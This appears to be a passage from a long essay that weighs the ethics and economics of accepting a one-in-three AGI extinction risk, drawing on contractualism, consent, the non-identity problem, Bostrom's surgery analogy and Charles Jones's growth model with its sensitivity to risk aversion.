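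A supporter of AGI could answer that it belongs to a larger system of science and industry that has already given Malawi vaccines and mobile phones. Hansson's rule allows this reply because it applies to whole systems. But almost any new danger could then satisfy the rule by being attached to an old benefit. It seems better to ask whether the system would benefit the farmer more with this risk than without it.

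Hansson argues that requiring everyone's consent would let each person veto everyone else's driving and heating, producing "a society of stalemates". Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, and John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility. Under Rawls's rule they would presumably refuse to build AGI, since the worst position would be that of a poor person who also died early in the catastrophe. Under Harsanyi's rule, the decision would depend on how good success would be. This approach therefore does not settle the delegates' existing disagreement about gambling.

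### Justifying a risk to each person

The farmer wants a justification addressed to one person, and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the theory that gives this demand the most weight. On this theory, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest complaint that any one person has against it with the strongest complaint that any one person has against the alternatives. Complaints from different people are not added together, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death.

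Contractualists disagree about how to handle risk. Johann Frick (2015) imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick takes the ex ante view, which judges complaints by each person's prospects beforehand. On this view, every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so nobody can complain if we choose it. Critics who take the ex post view judge complaints by what actually happens to people. They object that about a thousand children will almost certainly die, and that their complaints are much stronger than those of children who would have had a limp.

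Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Frick's approach has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept. Endörfer adds in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that Frick's approach cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015) that many contractualist principles in effect add up people's interests, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risks.

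The two views differ less about AGI than about vaccines. In Frick's case, a small risk to each child means that some children will almost certainly die. With AGI, there is a two-in-three chance that nobody dies and a one-in-three chance that everyone does. So someone who judges by final results must also take into account that probably nobody will have a complaint. On either view, the farmer's complaint has about a third of the weight of a complaint against certain death.

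Whether the possible benefits justify the risk depends on whose complaints we compare. Suppose AGI has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person twenty extra years of life, and we measure complaints in expected years. An eighty-year-old with nine years left would gain about ten years from building AGI. A twenty-year-old with sixty years left would lose about seven, and a five-year-old with seventy-five years left would lose about twelve. The five-year-old's complaint against building is the strongest, so the delegates should not build. But if success brought thirty extra years, the five-year-old would lose only five and the eighty-year-old would gain seventeen. The eighty-year-old's complaint against waiting would then be the strongest.

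These sums treat failing to save someone as just as bad as killing them, which most people deny. The eighty-year-old would die of an illness the delegates did not cause, whereas the child would die because of what the delegates approved. If complaints against being killed have more weight, twenty or thirty extra years might not outweigh them, though a much longer life still could.

Steuwer (2021) argues in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that we should reduce a complaint only for objective risk, not for our own ignorance. If the design of an AGI system already determines whether people can control it, "one in three" may reflect only the advisers' ignorance. The farmer would then have either a full complaint or none, and the delegates could not give it only a third of its usual weight.

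Contractualism also has difficulty explaining why the scale of the catastrophe matters. Because it does not add together different people's complaints, a one-in-three risk to eight billion people wrongs each of them no more than the same risk to one person would wrong that person. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe each other, so a contractualist may have other reasons to think extinction worse.

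### People who have not agreed

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save the family in the back five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the family first, whereas AI companies do not ask the people they endanger. Häggström does not want to give everyone a veto, since that would stop almost every large project. But he thinks the companies need collective consent from voters who understand the risk, in elections where it is a main issue. In his later essay *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

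Counting people instead of governments would answer the complaints about small states and unelected rulers. But even if two-thirds of humanity agreed, about 2.7 billion people would not have agreed, and they would have different reasons to object.

Adults who voted no would at least have had a say. Democracies sometimes risk the lives of people who were outvoted, most obviously by conscripting them. But about 2.5% of Americans who served in the Second World War died, so a one-in-three risk is about thirteen times as high. The risk from AGI would also fall on people too young, old or sick to fight, and conscientious objectors could not be exempted. Governments usually conscript people in response to a threat to the whole country, so people who regard ageing and disease as a similar threat may find the comparison more favourable to AGI.

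Many people would have no vote of their own, only a government that voted on their behalf. A delegate cannot consent to the risk for them, just as a mayor cannot consent to surgery for a town's residents. Governments may decide many things without their people's consent, but they should not then claim to have it. Some governments might also not tell their people about the vote, and people cannot have agreed to a risk they have never heard of.

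The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a system in which everyone may impose "normal" risks of death on everyone else, because each person gains the freedom to act. Nozick objected that this system is unfair to children (about 2.4 billion people are now under eighteen). A child killed in a traffic accident never gets to drive, and it does not help much that every adult once faced the same danger.

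Parents can agree to a dangerous operation if their child needs it, but research rules generally allow a healthy child to join a study that offers the child no benefit only if the risk is very small. AGI could benefit children more than anyone, because they would have the longest to enjoy it. But it is hard to imagine parents agreeing to an operation with a one-in-three chance of killing their healthy five-year-old, to prevent a disease expected in seventy years, when they could wait for a safer one.

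### People who may never exist

Future people cannot vote either, and it is unclear whether we could wrong them by letting humanity die out. Derek Parfit called the difficulty the non-identity problem. A couple who conceive even slightly later will have a different child. A large decision changes when people meet and have children, so after a few generations the world contains entirely different people than it otherwise would have. Parfit imagined a country that uses up its resources and leaves its descendants poorer. Those descendants would never have existed if the country had conserved its resources, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say whom the policy harmed. Parfit still thought the policy was wrong, which is why he called this a problem.

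AGI raises the same difficulty whether it succeeds or fails. If it causes extinction, the people who would have been born never exist and so cannot complain. In a 2017 article on what is wrong with human extinction, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns accepts this conclusion as a contractualist. On her view, preventing people from being born wrongs nobody, and neither does the loss of civilisation in itself. Extinction wrongs the people alive at the time, through painful or early deaths and the distress of knowing that their projects have no future. She thinks humanity could die out without anyone acting wrongly if everyone freely chose to have no children.

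If humans survived but permanently lost control, later generations could be in a similar position to the descendants in Parfit's example. They would owe their existence to the decision that took away their power over their own lives. Rahul Kumar, another contractualist, has argued that we have duties to whoever fills a certain role, such as being our descendant. Those people can complain that we failed in our duties to them, even if a better decision would have led to different people being born. His argument covers people born after a loss of control, but not people who are never born.

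In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker uses the non-identity problem to argue for building AGI. He says that we cannot sensibly ask future people whether they would accept the gamble, so we should consider only people alive now. Finneron-Burns starts from a similar premise but does not dismiss extinction, because she thinks existing people can complain about dying early. Leaving out future generations therefore removes much of the case against the gamble but none of the farmer's own complaint. Someone who thinks the loss of those generations is bad, even though it wrongs nobody, can still count it in the welfare sums discussed in a later section.

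Häggström has some sympathy for arguments about the distant future but now considers them an impractical detour, because AI may kill people who are already alive.

### Roulette or surgery

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and a one-in-three risk of catastrophe would be equivalent to playing with two bullets in six chambers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has accused the companies of playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth without permission. Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy have argued that the real risk is worse than one bullet in six chambers.

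Nick Bostrom rejects the comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that nearly everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient will live many more years in better health.

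Bostrom is right that the comparison with roulette leaves out the benefits. The victim of Thomson's player gains nothing from the game, whereas the farmer might gain a longer and richer life. But benefits are not enough to justify a risk that someone has refused. Even if the player gave the sleeping victim a fortune whenever the chamber was empty, the player would still wrong the victim, because the player could have woken the victim and asked.

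A risky operation is permissible largely because the patient has agreed to it. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and Häggström finds the omission "shockingly elitist". He doubts that most people would accept even a small chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand. He calls it paternalism to impose such a gamble on them because they supposedly misunderstand their own interests.

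The patient in the comparison also has only a few months to live, whereas Bostrom's own model assumes that people have an average of forty years left. A dying patient might sensibly accept a one-in-three risk of death in surgery, but someone with forty years left would usually ask whether the operation might be safer in ten years. Bostrom agrees that the best time to operate depends on how quickly the operation becomes safer, and he spends much of his paper trying to calculate that time. The section on longer lives discusses his calculation.

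Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. Those who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, though he notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild might prefer to wait. He also considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off, which would usually favour going faster. This is his best reply to the farmer, because a poor person who can expect fewer years than a Californian may be among those with most to gain. That depends on whether the benefits would reach Malawi, and on whether the farmer would rather take the gamble than raise a family in the world as it is.

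Humanity is more like a hospital with eight billion patients than a single patient, and the surgeons must operate on everyone or no one. Some patients are dying, others have only a cold, and two-thirds vote to operate. In an ordinary hospital, the patients who wanted surgery would have it and the others would go home. Here the vote would force surgery on patients who had refused it, and on children.

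Public health measures sometimes treat whole populations without asking each person. Some towns add fluoride to their drinking water to prevent tooth decay, and many people accept this even though a few residents object. But the risks are very small, and objectors can buy bottled water. Doctors also treat unconscious patients without consent, assuming they would have agreed. That justification does not apply to billions of adults who can be asked.

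The patients who want the operation also have a serious complaint. If a single refusal could stop it, the healthy would be condemning the dying to death. But the dying are asking for more than their own treatment. A patient has a right to refuse surgery and may have a right to seek it, but nobody has a right to make everyone else undergo it too. A government that stopped them would be protecting the other patients, unlike one that banned an experimental drug that endangers only those who choose to take it. The dying would have a stronger claim to the parts of AI research that might help them without putting everyone at risk.

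### Decker's charge of inconsistency

Decker thinks that people who object to imposing risk are hypocrites. They drive to work, although they may run somebody over, and they go out and talk to people, although they may pass on the flu. An illness spread this way could even, in principle, cause human extinction. He argues that if they accept these risks, they cannot object to AGI merely because it risks other people's lives, and that once they argue about which numbers to believe, they have conceded that the question is about consequences.

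He is right that nobody can consistently forbid every risk of extinction. Häggström makes the same point with the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that helped start the First World War. Anyone who crosses a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and we cross streets anyway.

But the size of the risk matters. The world's roughly 1.5 billion vehicles kill about 1.2 million people a year, so an average vehicle has about a one-in-1,250 chance of killing somebody in a year. In a town of 100,000 people, if the whole risk fell on the residents, each would face about a one-in-125-million chance of being killed by a particular neighbour's car that year. A one-in-three risk is about 40 million times higher. People can treat this difference as morally important without judging acts only by their consequences. For example, a drink-driving limit sets a threshold for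 risk, but drivers may not exceed it whenever they think the journey is worth the danger.

Decker could fall back on Nozick's problem and ask exactly where the limit is. Nobody has a convincing answer, but a vague boundary does not make every case doubtful. We can recognise a bald man without knowing exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Häggström describes how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has tried to set a personal limit, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Aaronson would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. That is far higher than most people would accept from a power station, but far below one in three. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them.

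Driving is also reciprocal. Drivers accept danger from each other in return for the same freedom, and even people without a car use buses, ambulances and shops that depend on the roads. Decker replies that AGI would also benefit everyone, and he believes all living people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. That may be true of a small risk, but it is a claim about what people want, and Häggström guesses the opposite. The obvious way to settle it is to ask people. If Decker is right, a worldwide vote would go his way, but it would still impose the risk on those who voted no.

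People can usually do something to avoid ordinary risks, such as crossing at the lights, getting a flu vaccine, or staying at home when an illness is spreading. Nobody could move away from an AGI that was trying to kill everyone. Hansson thinks we should not speak of informed consent when people cannot opt out. Decker could point out that people cannot fully escape traffic or air pollution either, and that we do not always regard them as wronged. But the less people can do to avoid a risk, the stronger the other reasons for imposing it have to be.

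Decker's more radical claim is that extinction merely brings forward deaths that would have happened anyway, but so does every murder. He also holds that the dead lose nothing, since they no longer experience anything. But if people lose nothing by dying early, it is hard to see how they would benefit from living longer, which is his main reason for building AGI. A commenter on his post argues that someone who cares mainly about people alive today should regard bringing their deaths forward as a very big deal.

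Decker's charge of inconsistency is stronger against people who would reject AGI at any risk, however small. Someone who drives every day but would refuse AGI even at a risk of one in a hundred million needs to explain the difference. They might answer that a car crash, unlike extinction, leaves other people to carry on. That answer relies on the value of humanity's future, which Finneron-Burns thinks gives nobody a complaint.

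## The growth argument for accepting a one-in-three chance

Decker judges AGI by its consequences, so he needs some way to weigh a much richer world against everyone's death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones offers one in his model, which is the source of the one-in-three figure. The figure already appears in notes on a talk Jones gave in May 2023 at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series. He set out the full argument that November in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024.

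### The planner's choice

Jones imagines a social planner who picks whatever gives the greatest total expected welfare. The planner has an AI that, each year it runs, raises consumption per person by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner decides only how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

At a growth rate g and yearly risk δ, consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT) over T years, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, as soon as the planner has chosen. If humanity survives, everyone consumes this higher amount every year from then on. T therefore measures how heavily the planner uses the AI, and no time passes in the model while the growth happens.

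American consumption has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones's assumption of 10% growth with AI is deliberately generous. He describes his risk figures, including the 1%, as "completely made up".

### What a year of life is worth

To compare consumption with lives, the planner needs to measure both in the same unit. Economists estimate the dollar value of a life from the choices people make about small risks of death. If someone will pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, they value their life at about $10 million in this sense. American government agencies use roughly that figure when they decide, for example, how safe to make a road. It comes to $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times that.

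The planner also needs to know how much good extra consumption does. The version that produces the one-in-three figure uses logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, whether it takes a person from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. Yearly utility is 6 + log c, where log is the natural logarithm and c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. At today's average, utility is 6, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

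A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to enjoy and each extra dollar matters less to them. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals yearly utility. This value is 6 today and would be 7 for someone who consumed 2.7 times as much.

### When to stop

Suppose there are N people, and the planner discounts the future at a rate ρ, which means giving less weight to later years. A yearly utility of u(c) that lasts forever is then worth u(c)/ρ, and expected welfare is

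e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c).

Running the AI slightly longer has a benefit and a cost. Consumption grows at the rate g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's yearly utility, where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The chance of losing everything also grows at the rate δ, which costs δ × u(c). The planner keeps going while the benefit is larger, and stops when the two are equal:

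u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the risk. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, that is 10 years of consumption.

The value of a year of life starts at 6 and has to reach 10, so log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of extinction. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

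The rule is easier to understand one year at a time. With logarithmic utility, a year of 10% growth adds 0.1 to yearly utility, however rich people are. At the start, when utility is 6, a 1% risk of losing everything lowers expected utility by 0.06, so the planner goes ahead. By the fortieth year utility has reached 10, and the same risk lowers expected utility by 0.1, which cancels the gain.

The table below shows what happens if the planner stops earlier or later.

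| Length of run | Consumption (today = 1) | Yearly utility if humanity survives | Chance of extinction | Expected yearly utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never starts | 1 | 6 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 20 years | 7.4 | 8 | 18% | 6.55 |
| 40 years | 55 | 10 | 33% | 6.70 |
| 60 years | 403 | 12 | 45% | 6.59 |
| 95 years | about 13,000 | 15.5 | 61% | 5.99 |

The best gamble is not much better than no gamble. A two-in-three chance of 55 times today's consumption, with a one-in-three chance of extinction, raises this planner's expected utility from 6 to 6.7. Doubling consumption with no risk would raise it by about the same amount, since the logarithm of 2 is about 0.7.

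### What the figure means

In Jones's model, 33% is the total extinction risk the planner would choose if free to stop using AI at any time. People often quote it as the largest risk the planner would accept, but the table shows that the planner would accept much more if the only alternative were never to use AI. A 60-year run with a 45% chance of extinction is still better than not starting, and a 95-year run with a 61% chance is about as good as not starting.

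The delegates in the UN example have to accept or refuse a single gamble, and cannot adjust the length of a run. Suppose AGI offered an immediate 55-fold rise in consumption at a one-time risk of extinction. Refusing would give a utility of 6 and success would give 10, so the planner should accept any risk below 1 − 6/10, or 40%. For a one-in-three risk to be acceptable, success must give a utility of at least 9, which takes a 20-fold rise in consumption.

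The 33% also depends heavily on the yearly risk, as the next table shows for the same 10% growth.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Best length of run | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 1.2 million-fold | 50% |
| 1% | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.5% | 7 years | 1.9-fold | 10% |
| 2% | 0 | none | 0% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never start, because g/δ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. The same is true at any yearly risk above about 1.7%. Jones regards this sensitivity as one of his main findings, since nobody knows whether the real figure is nearer 1% or 2%.

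In the top row, a safer AI leads to a higher total risk, because the planner uses it for much longer. As the yearly risk falls towards zero, the total chance of extinction on the best plan rises towards 63%. The same planner would accept a 10% chance of extinction from a fairly dangerous AI and a 50% chance from a much safer one, in exchange for consumption a million times today's. It would be strange to treat either number as a standard for how much risk a society should tolerate.

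### Why population and the discount rate do not matter

Neither the population N nor ρ appears in the stopping rule. With a larger population, more people could die but more would also get richer, so the two effects cancel and the answer is the same for a village as for eight billion people.

The discount rate cancels for a similar reason. In the model, extinction would destroy every future year, and growth would improve every future year by the same proportion. A planner who cares equally about people a thousand years from now has much more to lose than one who ignores them, but also proportionately more to gain. Counting future generations therefore makes no difference to the decision in this model, though many people consider their loss the strongest objection to risking extinction.

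The result depends on the growth and the danger arriving at once, and on the economy never growing without AI. Houlden's forum post for effective altruists, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, spreads the risk over time and lets the economy grow 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With utility very close to logarithmic, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the planner never turns it on. The discount rate matters again, because extinction in this version destroys a future that would have become richer anyway, and a patient planner gives that future more weight.

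### Counting death as zero

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. This is harmless by itself, because a utility scale, like a thermometer, can put its zero anywhere. The gap between the utility of being alive and that of being dead does matter, and Jones takes it from the $10 million figure. Without the added 6 in the formula, an average American today would have a utility of zero, the same as being dead.

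But the planner also gives extinction a utility of zero. This assumption makes the end of humanity exactly as bad as all the individual deaths and lost lives added together. Jones points out that his planner is therefore indifferent between 10% of people dying for certain and a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He adds that many people think the second is worse, and that their view could justify more caution.

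If extinction has a utility of −2, because it also ends everything that people have built and hoped to pass on, the planner has 8 to lose at the start instead of 6. The best run then shrinks from 40 years to 20, and the total risk from 33% to 18%. If extinction has a utility of −4, the planner should never start. Contractualists such as Finneron-Burns, who think that the loss of future people wrongs nobody, could still accept a utility of zero, but most people who are horrified by extinction probably could not.

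The figure of 6 also comes from American incomes. Jones notes that people in the poorest countries consume about a fiftieth as much as Americans do. By the same formula, a year of life at that level is worth only about two years of the person's own consumption, because an extra dollar does so much for them. If a farmer in Malawi lives at that level, and AI raised the farmer's consumption by 10% a year too, the farmer should want AI to run for about 29 years at a yearly risk of 2%, which means a total risk of 44%. Under the same conditions, the average American should refuse to start it. Jones also concludes that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people. But the formula only predicts what a person with logarithmic utility would choose, which doesn't show that the farmer has consented.

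### The Oppenheimer question

In his August slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the model to ask what he calls the Oppenheimer question. If nothing goes wrong, AGI raises growth to 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone. Should we develop it, and would we take a 1% risk, or 10%? With logarithmic utility, he writes, we should be "willing to take a 33% risk!"

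The name comes from a scene in the film *Oppenheimer* in which the physicists recalculate the chance that an atomic bomb will ignite the atmosphere and decide it is really small. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) said the scene made him wonder how small "really small" has to be.

The 33% is the total risk at which it is best to stop when each year of AI brings a new 1% risk, but the slide's question is about the highest one-time risk worth taking. Jones's paper has a second model for that question. In it, AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the danger comes only once, and the planner discounts the future. With utility very close to logarithmic, the highest acceptable risk is 35%. The two results are close by coincidence, but the 35% is more robust in one respect, because it does not depend on an invented yearly risk.

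Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use different assumptions and also conclude that a planner would tolerate much more extinction risk when utility is logarithmic or less curved than when it is more curved.

The gamble looks less attractive when one person takes it. If an American who consumes $40,000 a year were offered $800,000 a year for life, with a one-in-three chance of dying immediately, a person with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between accepting and refusing, and would accept $900,000. Most people would probably refuse, including Jones. He told the San Francisco audience that "there's no way I would take a one in three chance", and concluded that his own utility is not logarithmic.

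### The argument in steps

Jones never argues that society should take the gamble. Someone who wanted to argue for it from his model, perhaps a delegate who had voted yes, would have to say something like this:

1. If AGI goes well, it will raise consumption per person about 55-fold.
2. The total chance that it causes extinction is one in three.
3. The goodness of an outcome is the total utility of the people in it. Utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, a year of life today is worth about six years of consumption, and extinction counts as zero.
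4. Given all this, building AGI has a higher expected utility than not building it (6.7 against 6).
5. Society should choose whatever has the higher expected utility.
6. So society should accept the gamble.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first five statements has to accept the conclusion. The comparison of 6.7 with 6 follows from earlier statements, so an opponent has to dispute the forecasts, the way the argument values outcomes, or the rule that society should maximise expected utility.

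The forecast of 55-fold growth is very uncertain. Over the past 150 years, electricity, antibiotics and computers all failed to push American growth above 2% for long. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI could break this pattern, but expects "weak links" to slow the change. Weak links are tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold back everything depending on them, as one faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. In slides from February 2026, Jones concludes from his simulations that growth could explode, but slowly.

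A smaller gain would justify only a much smaller risk. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post on Jones's work, describes one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI takes over all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and raises output by only 19%. If consumption also rose by 19%, its log would rise by about 0.17, and the planner from the simple model would accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 2.8%, even with logarithmic utility. Defenders can reply that AGI would by definition match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including designing robots for physical work, so few weak links would remain in the long run. Jones takes this possibility seriously, but the delegates would need evidence for it.

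The weak links might not delay the danger as they delay growth. Jones suggests they could even bring it forward, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman at software but little use in a factory could help a criminal hack the financial system long before it made anyone 55 times richer. If he is right, yearly risk could be high and growth low in the early years, which would favour stopping at once under his rule.

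The one-in-three risk in the argument is the total risk the planner chooses to accept when Jones assumes a yearly risk of 1%. Because the figure depends on that assumption, a delegate who cites the model to show that a one-in-three risk is acceptable can't also cite it as evidence that the actual risk is one in three.

The claim that utility is logarithmic matters even more. Jones also considers a more sharply curved utility function, and with the same growth and yearly risk, the optimal total risk falls from 33% to 4%. The rule that society should maximise expected utility is a moral claim, but Jones adopts it as a standard modelling assumption without defending it. His planner decides for everyone and answers to nobody, and people who think the farmer has a right not to be gambled with will reject the rule whatever the numbers are.

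### What Jones concludes

In the paper's conclusion, Jones says he wanted to find out which assumptions drive the answer to whether AI should be shut down, not to give "a sharp answer" himself. He reports the one-in-three result as an example of how much depends on the shape of utility and the size of the risk. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, he calls the result surprising and cautions that none of his findings are predictive or prescriptive. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so take gambles that most people would refuse.

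Jones lists some omissions that make the gamble look better than it is. In the model, nobody can make the AI safer, but in reality spending on safety might lower the risk, and it might be best to delay until the risk stops falling. He writes that calculations like his would apply only then. A delegate who used the model to support building AGI now would therefore first have to show that waiting could not make it safer. The simple model also leaves out some benefits, especially longer lives, which Jones adds in his second model and which raise the acceptable risk substantially.

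Jones has since turned from asking how much risk to accept to asking how much to spend on reducing it. During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, as the agencies assume, then avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. Jones combined these figures with guesses about how well safety spending works. Across ten million simulations, with the initial risk of extinction between zero and 2%, the best amount to spend averaged about 8% of output. In a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

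Jones told the San Francisco audience that spending $100 billion a year on AI safety would be easy to justify, and guessed that the world was spending about $1 billion. He thought the heads of the AI companies would agree to slow down if they could verify that their rivals were doing the same, and that the United States and China could reach a similar deal with outside inspectors. He suggested taxing the chips used to train AI, both to slow AI development and to pay for safety research. He said a 10% tax would probably change nothing, so he proposed a tax of ten times the chips' price.

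## How far the growth argument depends on its assumptions

The growth argument assumes that utility is logarithmic, that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves, that growth would be 55-fold, and that the only choice is between gambling now and never gambling. The assumption about utility matters most, because how much the others matter depends on it.

### A ceiling on utility

Gamma, or risk aversion, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When gamma is 1, utility is logarithmic and rises without limit, but when gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling. Jones sets the scale so that a year of life in America today is still worth six years of consumption. With a gamma of 2, yearly utility is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. This gives 6 for the average American today, 6.5 for someone twice as rich and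 6.9 for someone ten times as rich, and it never reaches 7. Jones explains in slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, and that people who already live well need more years in which to enjoy their lives.

The planner in the simple model still runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With a gamma of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years instead of 40, and the total risk of extinction is 4% instead of 33%. With a gamma of 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, and the total risk is 2%.

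Even unlimited growth would not justify a one-in-three risk of catastrophe if gamma is 2. Suppose AGI gave everyone infinite consumption at once, with a one-time risk of killing everyone. Utility each year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so success would bring a utility of 7 every year. Without AGI, the economy would still grow by 2% a year, and 1/c would shrink towards zero. The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, which allows for impatience, births and deaths, so the discounted average of 1/c is one half and average utility is 6.5. The gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%.

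Jones's general formula for this cutoff is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where v is the value of a year of life today, g₀ is growth without AI and r is the discount rate. The first fraction is the share of the maximum utility that people still lack, which is 1/7 when gamma is 2. The second is the part of that gap that ordinary growth would leave open, which is 1/2. Multiplying them gives 1/14, or 7.1%. With a gamma of 3, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and the cutoff is 2.6%.

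The table shows how fast the acceptable risk falls as gamma rises. Jones calculated most of the entries for gamma values of 1, 2 and 3, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Gamma | Best total risk in the simple model | Highest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth | Highest one-time risk worth taking for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 33% | 36% | Anything short of certain extinction |
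| 1.25 | 13% | 17% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% | 3% |

For 10% growth, a one-in-three risk is acceptable only if gamma is below about 1.02. A planner with logarithmic utility, where gamma is 1, would also accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a gamma above 1.

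### What the evidence on gamma supports

Economists have estimated gamma in several ways and got different answers. In 2006 Raj Chetty inferred it from how people's working hours respond to changes in pay. He got values close to 1 and argued that values above 2 would not fit the data. Robert Hall found in 1988 that people hardly shift their spending between years when interest rates change, which implies a gamma well above 2. In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner cite both studies, treat 0.7 to 2 as the plausible range and prefer 1.5. The blogger harsimony also takes measured gamma to be around 1.5 in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024).

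The one-in-three result needs gamma to be almost exactly 1, the value for logarithmic utility. A delegate who favours building could fairly cite Chetty's work in support of that value, but no estimate is that precise. At a gamma of 1.5, the acceptable risk for 10% growth is 10%. These economists all studied ordinary changes in pay and interest rates, and a formula that fits those may be badly wrong about 55 times today's consumption. Hall's evidence has a further weakness, since gamma in these formulas describes both how people feel about risk and how they spread spending over time. Growiec and Prettner concede that somebody who smooths their spending carefully need not be equally cautious about extinction.

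### Is the ceiling real?

The ceiling might not be fixed. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with unlimited money can live better today than a thousand years ago, because they can buy medicines, foods and machines that did not exist then. If AGI led to equally important inventions, the ceiling would rise. With a gamma of 2, it would have to rise from 7 to about 9.75 before infinite consumption justified a one-in-three risk. But ordinary research also produces new goods, so only the additional inventions from AGI would count.

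The formula also gives absurd results for poor people. With a gamma of 2, yearly utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that a large part of humanity, including the farmer in Malawi, would be better off dead.

One repair is to calculate from the farmer's own starting point. Suppose a year of the farmer's life is worth two years of the farmer's consumption, as the logarithmic formula implied, and gamma is 2. If the farmer's income would grow by 2% a year anyway, the farmer should accept a risk of up to 17% for infinite consumption. If it would never grow without AGI, the limit is one in three. So even with sharply curved utility, a very poor person should take the gamble if success would bring them unlimited wealth and Malawi would make no progress at all without it. The section on permission covers whether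 the delegates should use the farmer's attitude to risk or somebody else's.

### How much the future counts

The weight on future generations cancels out in the simple model but not in Jones's second model, because there the economy keeps growing without AI. With a gamma of 2, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 10% at a discount rate of 5% to 7% at 2%, 3% at about 0.5%, and under 1% at 0.1%, and it approaches zero as the discount rate does.

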